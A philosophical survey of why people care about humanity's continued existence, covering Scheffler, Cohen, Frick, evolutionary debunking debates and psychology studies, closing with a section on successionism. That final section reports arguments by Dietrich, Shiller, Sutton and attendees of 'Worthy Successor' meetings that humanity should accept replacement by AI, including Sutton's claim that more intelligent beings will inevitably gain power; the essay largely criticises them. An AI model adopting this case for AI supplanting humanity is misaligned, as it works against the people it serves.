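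Much of this dismay might be horror at the deaths of people one loves. To remove that factor, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years. No one dies early in this infertility scenario, and the last generation grows old. In the novel people become listless, and even sex loses so much of its appeal that the government opens pornography shops to revive it. Scheffler's argument does not require every detail to be convincing. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to engage in them, and become emotionally detached from them.

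The youngest people would have a selfish reason for despair, because nobody would be left to look after them in old age. Scheffler imagines robots caring for them and still finds it incredible that they would face the end calmly. He also doesn't think the trouble is only that people's expectations have been upset, because someone who had always known she belonged to the last generation might never have had much confidence in what she was doing.

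The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Death and the Afterlife* points out that many people have given up hope of personal immortality and still consider their projects very important. Scheffler concludes from contrasts like this that, in some respects, the future existence of strangers matters more to us than our own survival. But Hiller observes in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* (2023) that people's behaviour may suggest they value future generations much less than present ones. The inference itself is also doubtful, because depending on something is different from valuing it highly. A violinist might find her days emptier after losing her hearing than after losing her brother, even if she would have given up her hearing to save him.

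### Whether the work would really be worth less

The conjecture is about people's attitudes, which may be mistaken. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make the last generation falsely believe that others would follow them. The drug would restore their enthusiasm, but before taking it they would not expect it to make their work worthwhile again. So they seem to believe that the work's value depends on actually having successors. Scheffler thinks they would be right about cancer research and is less certain about scholarship. A historian who gave up his study of the Bulgarian army might be making a mistake, or he might have discovered how much the value of such a study had always depended on its place in a continuing history.

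Harry Frankfurt and Susan Wolf, two of the philosophers who commented on the lectures, doubted that the damage would be so widespread. Frankfurt thought that whatever people value for its own sake could still matter. Four friends who play quartets every week, for example, might keep playing until the end, and the music would be no worse. Scheffler himself makes some exceptions. He thinks that a hotel in Monopoly never really mattered, that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would keep much of its importance.

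Even the modest version gives Williams something he lacked, a reason to want future people to exist that doesn't depend on the point of view of the universe. The lexicographer who works for readers she will never meet has a reason to want them to exist because of what she already cares about. But only people like her have this reason. Scheffler says that by "we" he means himself and anyone who shares his attitudes, however many they are. The accountant who cares only about the total amount of good may not be among them.

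### The same scenario with heirs

The plan the midwife has to vote on is close to the infertility scenario, except that other beings take humanity's place. In a note to the lectures, Scheffler considers a similar case, in which a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly emerges on earth as human beings die out. He allows that they might provide "some consolation", depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts that they would seem as good as human successors, partly because we might not feel that we had any place in that future. He says that dying is more like leaving a party early if friends will remember you, and that without them the future is more like a gathering of strangers.

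Seana Shiffrin, another commentator, is less worried by nonhuman heirs. According to a reader's summary of her comments, *Shiffrin, Seana Valentine* (2014), she would find humanity's end less troubling than doomsday if another rational species followed us and appreciated what we had valued and why. She thinks doomsday is dreadful because valuable things would end for no reason or for bad reasons, and the practice of valuing anything would end with them. Under the midwife's plan, others would go on valuing things, and humanity would end for a reason. The midwife can reply that it is a bad reason, but she then has to explain what is wrong with it, and the afterlife conjecture does not provide that explanation.

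John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies, also loosens the requirement by defining the collective afterlife so that "human-like beings" with similar goals would be enough. Human successors might not meet even that condition, since people in a thousand years may have quite different goals from ours.

How much artificial heirs could do for people depends on the project. An astronomer can leave them a half-finished catalogue of stars. A composer can leave them her scores, though she might see little point in doing so if they could not enjoy the music. A cancer researcher's heirs would have no tumours to treat, and a midwife could not hand on her work at all. So artificial heirs who continued our science and music, and remembered us, could supply much of what Scheffler says our projects need, except where a project aims to do something for human beings.

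Beings whom people had brought up and argued with, and who kept those people's letters, might also be less like strangers to them than Scheffler's new species, which appears from nowhere. After those people died, such beings could feel closer to them than humans five thousand years from now who had never heard of them. Scheffler still thinks it important that *human beings* survive, even though their values will change in ways we cannot foresee and may not like. Our need for successors to carry on our projects does not explain that attachment.

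### Four reasons to care about future generations

Scheffler discusses this attachment directly in *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018). Philosophers who write about the distant future often look for a population axiology, a theory that ranks possible populations by how good they would be overall. Scheffler asks why such a ranking should motivate anyone. Critics of Sidgwick ask much the same about his step from what is good to what a person has reason to do.

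Instead of impartial beneficence, he offers four kinds of reason, all rooted in what people already care about. Reasons of interest come from the afterlife conjecture, since we want to live worthwhile lives and need successors to do so. Reasons of love come from caring about humanity itself. Reasons of valuation come from wanting the things we value to last, because someone who values a language or a craft cares whether it disappears. Reasons of reciprocity come from mutual dependence, since later generations depend on us for their existence and the condition of their world, and we depend on them for the point of much that we do.

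Artificial heirs could satisfy a good part of three of these. They could give our work a future and keep a language in use, and they and we would depend on each other. The exception is love of humanity, if that means love of human beings and not of whatever comes next.

His account of valuing makes this harder to settle. He says that valuing something involves being attached to it, and that people can be attached only to what they are acquainted with. Nobody is acquainted with people who do not exist yet, so nobody is attached to either the humans or the artificial beings of the year 3000. People can, however, be attached to humanity as it has been up to now, and that attachment makes them want "the chain of generations" to continue. This wish does not support replacing humanity with other beings merely because they would be better. But it does not determine what counts as a link in the chain.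 An adopted daughter continues a family without descending from it, and someone might say that a mind made and taught by human beings would continue humanity in the same way.

In her review of the book, Hilary Greaves objects that if the reasons of interest are reasons of self-interest, it is "somewhat grotesque" to give them much attention when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. That is a fair objection to someone who wants humanity to survive only so that he can feel better about his own life, but not to someone who loves humanity, since she is not thinking about herself. And if the happiness of quadrillions is what counts, it would count just as much in nonhuman beings, so Greaves's point does not support the midwife.

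Greaves also notes that Scheffler starts from the fact that future generations already matter to us, rather than from how much they matter from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick would treat this as a fact about human psychology with no authority over what we ought to want, whereas Williams thinks any reason has to start from what already matters to us.

### Keeping a thing when a better one is on offer

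None of this explains why someone who loves humanity should refuse to trade it for something better. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when more valuable things could replace them. This bias is unrelated to party politics, and Cohen was a socialist. He contrasts it with maximizing value. Suppose you can either add something worth 5 units to the world without losing anything, or destroy something worth 5 to make room for something worth 10. A maximizer has no preference, because the total rises by 5 either way. Cohen thinks the second choice involves a loss that the first does not, because something worth having has been destroyed.

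Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* describes Cohen's bias toward keeping things as non-absolute, and distinguishes the considerations behind it. One is *personal value*, which a thing has because of its special relation to someone. Another is *particular value*, where a person values a thing as the particular thing it is and not merely for the amount of value in it. Cohen adds, more briefly, that we must accept some things as given and not try to shape everything.

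Suppose a council could replace an old orchard with a more productive one. The woman whose grandfather planted it has a reason to keep it that her neighbours lack, because it has personal value for her. But a visitor with no connection to the place may also think it a pity to replace those trees with better ones. The visitor is responding to the orchard's particular value.

The loyalty to humanity that Williams describes is close to personal value, since human beings have it towards their own kind. Particular value would give outsiders a reason to preserve humanity too. The wise aliens who want to be rid of us would be proposing to destroy something valuable, and so would human settlers who wanted to clear another planet of its quarrelsome inhabitants. This gives particular value an advantage over Williams's question "Which side are you on?", which the settlers could also ask in their own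 defence.

A utilitarian can answer that the bias is only affection. No sane father would exchange his children for happier ones, and that is a good thing, but it hardly follows that whatever exists has a special claim on everybody. Cohen thinks the bias is rational and not just fortunate. On Williams's view of reasons, though, the bias may still give the accountant no reason to act. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, finds problems in some versions of conservatism and prefers one based on how a choice affects the valuable object itself. Cutting down an orchard plainly affects it, but if everyone chooses to have no children, it is less clear that anything bad happens to humanity apart from what happens to people.

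Under the midwife's plan, everyone now alive would live until they died in the ordinary way, so if individual people are the valuable things we should keep, the plan destroys none of them. Cohen's bias counts against the plan only if humanity is itself one of those things. Mogensen reports in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that some philosophers think it is.

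If they are right, no artificial heir could satisfy the attachment, however well it played Bach, for the same reason that a better orchard would not be *that* orchard. But artificial heirs might satisfy an attachment to a particular musical tradition. When players in Tokyo learned to play quartets from players in Vienna, they carried on that tradition, and artificial heirs who learned it from human teachers might do so too. Attachment to a particular thing therefore rules out replacing humanity with artificial heirs only when that thing is humanity or the people in it.

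The same attachment is also a reason to preserve other things worth keeping once they exist, not just humanity. If the successors already lived beside us, wiping them out to make room for more people would be the kind of loss Cohen describes.

### What is valuable about humanity

Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. He contrasts this with the view that we should ensure humanity's survival to maximize the number of happy lives. On that view, trillions of people all living at once before dying out would be as good as the same number spread over many thousands of years. If humanity has final value, the fitting response is to sustain it, and we can cherish it without wanting more copies of it.

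In *‘Humanity’*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that this proves too little. One can respect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building more sphinxes, because the Sphinx lasts. But human beings die, so if respecting them does not commit anyone to creating more, people could respect human value perfectly and let humanity end. Frick told her that he did not intend this conclusion. Her comparison with a forest suggests how he could avoid it. Someone who wants to keep a forest has to replace the trees that die, but has no reason to plant as many as the earth will hold.

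Frick thinks humanity is specially valuable because of its capacities, including language, rational thought, art, a sense of history and sensitivity to moral reasons. Artificial heirs might have all of these. He also imagines human generations who each start from scratch, knowing nothing of earlier ones, and says that much of what we mean by "humanity" would then be lost. By that standard, artificial heirs who had read our books would preserve something that those human generations would not. To prefer humanity to such heirs, Frick needs Cohen's idea that already having a valuable thing is different from being able to get another with the same merits.

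### Who could complain

In an earlier article, *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. On this theory, objections have to come from individuals and concern what happens to them. She considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or early death to people who already exist, and cause them psychological distress. She accepts only the last two, because people who are never born have no complaint about it and civilisation is not an individual.

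The plan the midwife votes on involves no killing, so its opponents would have to object to the distress it causes. If the afterlife conjecture is right, that distress might be great, because the last generation would live for decades without much faith in what it was doing. But the objection weakens the more the successors console people, and a town of contented astronomers would feel hardly any distress. One could also argue that people who are never born have claims, but this would not clearly help humanity's case, since the successors would have the same claims if people voted the plan down.

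Finneron-Burns later considered artificial successors herself, in the article on the meaning of "humanity". She thinks we should not say that humanity has survived if a virus has removed everyone's ability to reason, or if all human lives have become wretched, so the existence of the species cannot be enough. One might instead define humanity by what people can do. Toby Ord, who writes about threats to humanity's future, would count new kinds of moral agent as part of humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originated on Earth. Under either definition, conscious machines, or minds copied from human brains into computers, could carry on humanity after the last human being had died.

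She resists this with Williams's distinction between importance to the universe and importance to us, since it can matter to us that our own kind, rather than robots, writes the symphonies. She therefore defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, and concludes that if humans are gone, it is no better for other intelligent life to continue than for no intelligent life to continue.

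The distinction supports a preference for human beings, but not a conclusion that strong. People who care most that humans write symphonies may also care that someone writes them. Similarly, an astronomer in the last human generation would probably feel better about leaving her catalogue to an artificial colleague than in an empty building.

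## 2014 onwards: The reply that impartiality belongs to reason, and what psychology finds

Scheffler and Cohen start from attachments that people already have, but a utilitarian can ask why anyone should trust those attachments. Parents who favoured their own children left more descendants than parents who did not, so people would feel that their own children matter more whether or not it was true. De Lazari-Radek and Singer used this doubt to defend Sidgwick, first in a 2012 article and then in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They claim that the impartial standpoint is that of a rational being. If so, it can hardly be alien to human practical reason. Thomas Nagel had earlier given a more modest answer of the same kind.

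### Nagel's objective self

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel points out that a person can picture the world, including everyone in it, without marking anyone as "me". Suppose a woman reads in the paper that a cancelled train left forty passengers on a platform overnight. She was one of them, but the report leaves nothing out by not saying so. She can think about her whole life in this way, as one life among billions. Nagel uses the term "objective self" for a person considered as the subject of this detached view.

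Nagel thinks that pain still looks bad from the detached view. If the woman thinks about one passenger's migraine without asking whose it is, it seems no less awful, and everyone has some reason to want such pain to stop. So Nagel has an answer to Williams's complaint that no human life is led from the universe's point of view. The woman can take up the detached view and still be herself, because the ability to see oneself as one person among others is an ordinary part of being a person.

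But Nagel did not think that the detached view should replace the personal one. A man who longs to climb Kilimanjaro has a reason to train for it, while strangers have no reason to pay for his flight merely because he wants to go. Nagel also accepted that some kinds of act can be wrong even when they would prevent more acts of the same kind, and he doubted that anyone could fully reconcile the two views. He thought the impartial view gives people reasons but does not always override the personal one. De Lazari-Radek and Singer want the stronger conclusion that all reasons for action are impartial.

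### A belief with no survival value

They reached it through an argument that seemed to threaten the whole of ethics. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. This is awkward for moral realists, who believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks. If selection had no connection with moral truth, our moral beliefs could be mostly true only by a remarkable coincidence. Realists could say instead that ancestors who grasped moral truths survived better. But it is a simpler and better scientific explanation that certain attitudes helped people to leave descendants, whether or not those attitudes were correct. Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, recounts Street's suggestion that if we had evolved to be more like lions, we would be more willing to accept the killing of other people's offspring.

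De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept this argument for much of ordinary morality, but not for Sidgwick's maxim of benevolence, which they call universal benevolence. In a passage that Schultz quotes, they say that an intuition is as reliable as it can be if it meets three conditions. Someone who reflects on it carefully finds it self-evident, other careful thinkers independently agree, and it cannot plausibly be explained as the product of a psychological process that does not track truth. Looking out of the window tracks the truth about rain, because people who do it tend to believe that it is raining only when it is. Natural selection tends to produce beliefs that help people reproduce, so the belief that one's own children matter more would have spread even if it were false, and it fails the last condition. Universal benevolence meets that condition, because people who acted on it would usually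 have left fewer descendants.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer then have to explain how anyone came to believe in impartiality. They suggest that reason may have evolved as a package. People who could reason were better at solving problems that threatened their survival, and the same capacity later enabled their descendants to do advanced physics, which had no survival value. It might also enable people to see that their own good is not specially important. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that evolution usually works piecemeal, and that mathematical reasoning uses a different part of the brain from deductive reasoning. They say it would undermine their argument if researchers showed that there was no such package.

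The argument lets Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer Williams without finding a flaw in the thinking of the mother at the pharmacy. They can say that she would have thought her son's claim special whether or not it was, so her belief is not evidence that it is. This does not prove her wrong, and in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016) they call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

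### Brothers, cousins and egoists

Their original target was egoism, which Sidgwick had been unable to refute. Crisp objects that natural selection would produce something like kin altruism, a readiness to make sacrifices for relatives, rather than egoism. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would not lay down his life for his brother, but would do so for two brothers or eight cousins. A man shares on average half of his genes with a brother and an eighth with a first cousin, so two brothers or eight cousins matter as much to the survival of his genes as he does. An egoist who did not care about his relatives would not give up his life for any number of them. Crisp adds that people who cared only about themselves would have had little reason to go through childbirth and bring up children. He concludes that egoism is no more open to an evolutionary explanation than universal benevolence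 is.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek grant that egoism and kin altruism are different principles, but say that people who followed either one would mostly behave alike. Someone who saves his own life can go on to have children or help the ones he has, while giving his winter coat to a stranger he will never meet again usually does nothing for his genes. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, thinks they explain the wrong belief. Evolution may well account for the belief that people have reason to look after themselves, but universal benevolence implies that too, since each person's own good is part of the total. The egoist claims that people have reason to look after *only* themselves, and people who lived by that in the small communities of our ancestors would probably have done badly.

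Crisp and Kahane seem right about egoism, but their point doesn't defend the mother's belief, which is the one natural selection explains best if it favours kin altruism. Crisp replies that explaining a belief need not discredit it. Our ancestors may have learned to add because they had to share out food, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that people who added wrongly would have shared out the food badly, so in arithmetic the useful beliefs had to be true. A mother who favoured her own child without any justification would have had just as many grandchildren. This answers the comparison with arithmetic, but Crisp also says that the vast majority of people, if they reflected properly, would reject the idea that they owe their own children no more than anyone else's. He admits that the strength of this conviction does not show that it is true,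 but thinks the same applies to the conviction that everyone's good counts equally.

Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, doubts that evolution explains even family duties very well. He imagines Jack, who is too old to father more children and can do either a great deal for his very elderly mother or a little for his 33-year-old daughter. Common sense favours helping his mother, although his daughter is the one likely to pass on his genes. Singer and de Lazari-Radek point out that a utilitarian would agree, because the mother would benefit more. To test whether her being his mother matters in itself, they add a stranger who would benefit even more. If people still think Jack should help his mother, this may be because they learned their morality from parents, who stand to gain from it.

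But if upbringing can discredit a belief, it may discredit belief in universal benevolence too. Hooker suggests that this belief might have spread because people associated it with a perfectly impartial and benevolent god. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had cited the agreement of leading Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist thinkers as support for the principle. Crisp replies that these thinkers agree on something much less rigorous than Sidgwick's principle. The Golden Rule, for example, seems to allow people as much concern for themselves as for others, so an egoist could claim some support from the same traditions.

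The evolutionary argument is also weaker against loyalty to humanity than against loyalty to one's family. Singer and de Lazari-Radek say that evolution would have given people concern for kin, for those they could cooperate with, and for other members of their group, which typically had no more than 200 members. They would not expect it to produce concern for anyone else. The midwife who votes against replacement is loyal to more than eight billion people, nearly all of them outsiders in this sense. If universal benevolence is more credible because natural selection would not have produced it, her loyalty is somewhat more credible too. Singer could reply that the midwife has merely extended a tribal feeling to a larger tribe, but Crisp says that universal benevolence may itself be an extension of ordinary concern for others. If so, it has been extended at least as far as her loyalty, since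 it covers all sentient beings. A utilitarian may answer that stopping at one's own species is arbitrary, but that is Singer's older argument about speciesism, which does not depend on evolution.

### Whether the badness of pain survives

Kahane's main objection is more damaging. Universal benevolence does not specify what is good for anyone, so utilitarians have to add a belief about that, such as the belief that pain is bad. Hardly any belief about value is easier to explain by natural selection. Kahane quotes Street, who asks her readers to imagine how few descendants a creature would leave if it enjoyed breaking its bones. If an evolutionary origin discredits the mother's belief about her son, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Beliefs about well-being that evolution does not readily explain are more likely to survive this argument, but they include the belief that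 the best life is one of celibate communion with God.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer had anticipated part of this. They replied that if evolution could explain every theory of well-being, no theory would have an advantage over the others, but this would not show them all to be false. Kahane agrees that it would not show them to be false, but says it would leave nobody with a reason to believe any of them. He compares this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because they were brainwashed. They should not just resume the argument, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great.

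Utilitarians could say that careful reflection confirms that pain is bad, whatever first led people to think so. But the mother can say that careful reflection confirms that she should put her son first. If they tell her that this only feels like reason and is really the influence of evolution, a sceptic can tell them the same about pain. Kahane concludes that the argument discredits either both beliefs or neither. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, similarly argues that either both sides of Sidgwick's dualism, egoism and utilitarianism, are open to debunking or neither is.

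A utilitarian's most promising reply is that people do not need intuition to know that pain is bad, because anyone with a burnt hand can feel that it is. Kahane answers in a note that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is bad, and that an evolutionary explanation could undermine the second kind of knowledge. Still, it is harder to doubt that agony is bad while one is in agony than to doubt that one's own child matters more than another. But the man with the burnt hand feels, at most, that *he* has a reason to pull it away. That feeling does not show that his pain also gives a stranger a reason, so a utilitarian needs the step from value to reasons that Sidgwick's critics have always questioned.

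Street herself thinks her argument applies to all value, not just some of our values. She finds it unbelievable that nobody knows whether pain is bad, so she gives up moral realism and holds that things are good or bad because of the attitudes of those who value them. On this view there is no independent truth that our evolved values might have missed. Pain is bad because creatures like us mind it so much, and the mother's love gives her a reason too. This is close to Williams's account of internal reasons, and it gives impartiality no more authority than each person's own concerns give it. Kahane thinks many people would rather accept a view like this and keep the belief that pain is bad than keep universal benevolence without that belief. He wonders whether even de Lazari-Radek and Singer would choose differently.

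Some philosophers question a premise that all these arguments share. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* casts doubt on the hypotheses about human evolution that Street and Richard Joyce, another leading debunker, rely on. If morality is not a product of natural selection, nobody can use its evolution to discredit either partiality or the belief that pain is bad.

### Your actual standpoint

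Parfit thought the evolutionary argument had some force, but he denied that all reasons are impartial. In one of his cases, you can save either yourself or a stranger from a shipwreck. You could expect thirty more happy years, and she could expect thirty-two. Parfit thinks you have only a weak moral reason to save her, because the outcome would be only slightly better, and a strong self-interested reason to save yourself. So you have sufficient reason to save yourself, even if consequentialists are right that it would be wrong.

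Singer and de Lazari-Radek reject this way of describing the choice. They argue that, from an impartial standpoint, her interest in living for thirty-two years is stronger than yours in living for thirty, and that your reason seems stronger only from your own standpoint. They also suspect that readers who agree with Parfit are thinking about what would move them to act, not about what they have reason to do. They report Parfit's private reply that it is more plausible to tell people to ignore a partial standpoint than their *actual* standpoint.

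Williams had made much the same objection when he insisted that a person who reflects is still the person who has to act. Singer and de Lazari-Radek admit that the partial standpoint is the one you occupy, but they think the important question is which standpoint is more likely to be rational. Their answer appeals to their evolutionary argument and to an older argument of Parfit's, that how bad a pain is depends no more on who feels it than on when it occurs. But Parfit's argument concerns how bad a pain is, not who has reason to relieve it. Their answer therefore depends mostly on the evolutionary argument, which cannot give it enough support if Kahane is right.

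Crisp has since moved closer to them. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, imagines travellers visiting two planets. On one, the inhabitants sacrifice good things for no reason. On the other, they are completely unselfish and do not care whether a benefit goes to themselves or to someone else. He finds the rationality of the wasteful inhabitants more doubtful than that of the unselfish ones. He also thinks egoism is less secure because it depends on the ordinary belief in a self that lasts through time, a belief he now finds less convincing.

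This concedes less to Sidgwick than it may seem. The principle that Crisp calls incontrovertible is that there is a reason to produce the most happiness *other things being equal*, and he allows that other considerations, including partiality towards relatives and friends, might outweigh it. As Hurka pointed out, Sidgwick needed more than that. The story of the unselfish planet suggests that a being could be rational without favouring itself, but not that a being who favours its own children must be irrational. Crisp himself advises suspending judgement, since equally able philosophers continue to disagree.

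### How common impartial concern is

Psychologists can find out how many people care about strangers impartially, and what those people sacrifice to live that way. Their findings bear on the claim that the universe-wide standpoint is too remote from human life for people to adopt or live by. But the findings cannot show that impartial reasons have authority over anyone, because most people could be wrong about what they have reason to do.

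For years, psychologists studied utilitarian thinking mostly by asking whether people would sacrifice one person to save several. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) objected that such dilemmas leave out the positive core of utilitarianism, which is impartial concern for everyone's well-being. They developed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure this concern separately from willingness to cause harm. People rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four are about harming people for a greater good, such as torturing an innocent person to prevent a bomb from killing hundreds (an item listed in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, a study that used the scale). The other five measure impartial concern, which Kahane and colleagues call impartial beneficence. One is that people are morally required to sacrifice their own leg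 if that is the only way to save someone else's life in an emergency.

The two attitudes were independent of each other in the general population and closely associated only in a sample of moral philosophers. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to feel more concern for others and to identify more with humanity as a whole, while people more willing to accept harm tended to feel less concern for others and to have more psychopathic traits. This makes it hard to dismiss impartial concern as something only a cold or calculating person could have. It may come from the same sympathy that makes people good friends, though a correlation cannot establish that.

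The scale is weaker evidence of whether anyone lives impartially. According to *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, three of the five statements on impartial beneficence concern duties to help, one treats failing to help as being as wrong as doing harm, and only one concerns impartiality between people who are close and people who are not. Someone could score high because he believes in making great sacrifices, even if he would make them for his own family first. People might also agree on a questionnaire that they should sacrifice a leg without being willing to do it.

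Williams supposed that a wife might hope her husband would save her without consulting a principle. People do seem to be wary of partners who reason as consequentialists. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) asked 2,086 participants across four studies which kinds of people they would prefer in various relationships. Participants clearly preferred people who refused to harm one person to save many. They also preferred people who favoured those close to them over people who helped impartially, but less strongly. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* reports three later experiments, with 1,378 participants, in which bystanders cooperated less when an agent was impartial rather than partial. They also thought the impartial agent less warm, though this effect depended partly on how strongly they believed in impartial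 beneficence.

These findings support Railton's story about John and Juan better than they support Williams. If people trust and cooperate less with someone who treats everyone alike, a consequentialist has a practical reason to have close friends and stand by them. The findings do not show that the impartial person is mistaken. People benefit from having friends who favour them, so a utilitarian will not be surprised that they prefer partial people.

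Some people make large sacrifices for those they have never met. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 19 people who had given a kidney to a stranger and 20 who had not. In the donors, the right amygdala, a part of the brain involved in recognising fear, was larger on average and responded more strongly to pictures of frightened faces. In later research by Marsh's group, most people became much less generous with money as the recipient became more distant from them, but donors' generosity fell less. The donors may have been responding to other people's distress, though, without any thought of the universe's point of view. Giving a kidney is also a single act, whereas Sidgwick's principle applies to every choice a person makes.

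Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, studied how 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British student samples judge human extinction. Participants thought that people ought to prevent it. The researchers also asked them to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Someone who thinks extinction is uniquely bad will say that the difference between the second and third outcomes is greater than the difference between the first and second. In the basic version of the question, fewer than a quarter of people said this. Most participants seem to have been thinking about the people who would die, as Finneron-Burns does when she looks for someone who could complain.

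But when the researchers asked people to suppose that survival would lead to a very long and extremely good future, more than three quarters judged extinction uniquely bad. So ordinary people, without studying moral philosophy, will give weight to the good of people who do not exist yet, at least when someone draws their attention to it. The universe's point of view requires this, among other things. However, the good future in the question was a human one, so the answers do not show whether people would value such a future equally for other beings.

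More people also judged extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe made everyone infertile but killed nobody, and when the question was about an animal species instead of humans. The midwife's plan resembles the infertility case, where the answers suggest that some people mind the end of humanity itself, apart from any deaths. The answers about animals may reflect a similar attitude. Someone sorry to see the last rhinoceros die would probably not feel much better on hearing that a healthier and happier animal would take its place.

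## To 2026: Whether the impartial standpoint recommends accepting replacement

Schubert and colleagues described a good future with human beings in it to their participants. Several writers have asked whether an equally good or better future without human beings would be worth as much, and a few have concluded that people should let such a future replace them. Successionism is the view that humanity should welcome replacement by artificial minds if these would be better bearers of value. Replacement means that humanity ends and other beings succeed it, whether they kill us, displace us or arrive while we voluntarily die out.

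The argument for accepting replacement can start from Sidgwick's standpoint:

1. Equal goods count equally, whoever has them.
2. Artificial successors could have far more good in their lives than human beings do.
3. People ought to accept whatever outcome is best, judged impartially.
4. So people ought to accept replacement by such successors.

The fact that successors could live better lives does not show that people ought to accept being replaced by them. The successors might not actually live better lives, and even if they did, some other outcome might be better still, such as one in which they and human beings both do well. An advocate of replacement has to show that it is the best outcome actually available. Williams and other critics of Sidgwick will reject the premise that people ought to accept whatever is best, but a utilitarian who accepts it may still conclude that replacement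 is not the best outcome.

### The advocates

The philosopher Eric Dietrich (2007), in *After The Humans Are Gone*, argued mainly from the harm people do. Human beings are causing a mass extinction, and he thinks much of our cruelty to one another has evolutionary roots that education cannot reach. He proposed that we build machines with only what is good in us, including art and science, and then "exit, stage left". But a trait with an evolutionary origin can still respond to circumstances. Murder is many times more common in some countries than in others, though their people share the same evolutionary history. And if the problem is the harm we do, fewer or better-behaved human beings would also solve it.

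Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, gives a more careful version. He assumes that people will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, and that these minds need not share our ageing, cruelty or tendency to want what we cannot have. His principle is that we should make later generations much better off whenever this would require comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who those generations are. He does not assume that we must always bring about the best outcome. Because land, energy and effort are limited, he thinks we should let our species die out and devote these resources to artificial lives once those lives are much better than human ones and use resources more efficiently.

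Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with one that most people already accept. It would be wrong to go on heating the planet for our own profit, even though the people who suffer from the heat would never have been born under different policies. If no particular person ends up worse off, the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller sees no good reason to accept a duty not to lower the well-being of future generations but reject a similar duty to raise it. He adds that most large policies have both good and bad effects on later generations, and that we could hardly adopt any of them if only the bad effects counted.

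One can let good effects offset bad ones without accepting a duty to pursue every good effect. A surgeon may justify the pain of an operation by its benefit to her patient, but she has no duty to operate on people who are well. The climate comparison is also inexact, because polluters leave later people with lives of hardship, while people who decline to be replaced leave later people with ordinary human lives, which most of them will be glad to have. Shiller does not need a strict duty, however. He allows that we may do nothing wrong by carrying on, and concludes only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species".

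The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, proposed at a 2023 conference session that people should not resist the rise of AI, and suggested that AI systems might one day become our "successors". Rifat describes the session in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Sutton later told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that succession by AI or by augmented humans is inevitable. He argued that no government or consensus controls all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He then invited listeners to step aside from being human and "just take the point of view of the universe". The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends embracing the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

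Sidgwick used the phrase to compare equal goods in different lives, so that even a stranger's toothache mattered, whereas Sutton uses it to describe great stages of the universe, from dust and stars to living things and now to designed minds. A stage can be large and new without being good for anyone. Sutton's usage is close to the cosmic scale of importance that Williams thought did not exist. Even if succession is inevitable, that doesn't give anyone a reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable too, and people still have good reason to put it off and to care how it happens.

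Other advocates work in or near the AI industry. In 2015 Google's cofounder Larry Page called Elon Musk a speciesist for preferring human beings to future digital life. Daniel Faggella, who studies the AI market, has organised meetings on what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" that it, and not humanity, determine the future of life. About 100 guests attended his San Francisco meeting in June 2025, according to a news report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended another meeting in New York that September, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He described humanity as a torch carrying that flame, and asked whether we should make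 way if AI could carry it further.

The people at these meetings wanted different things. Some hoped to merge with machines or to live much longer. A researcher from a large AI company told Vox's reporter that it would be all right if no human beings survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. On impartial terms this is a weak consolation, because a library on a dead planet would also preserve the human spirit in this sense without making anyone better off.

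### The humanist replies

Vox's reporter answers that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to ourselves, which is similar to what Williams said about importance. A successionist can reply that the successors, once they existed, would be valuable to themselves too. But a humanist can still ask why creating them should take priority over the people who already exist.

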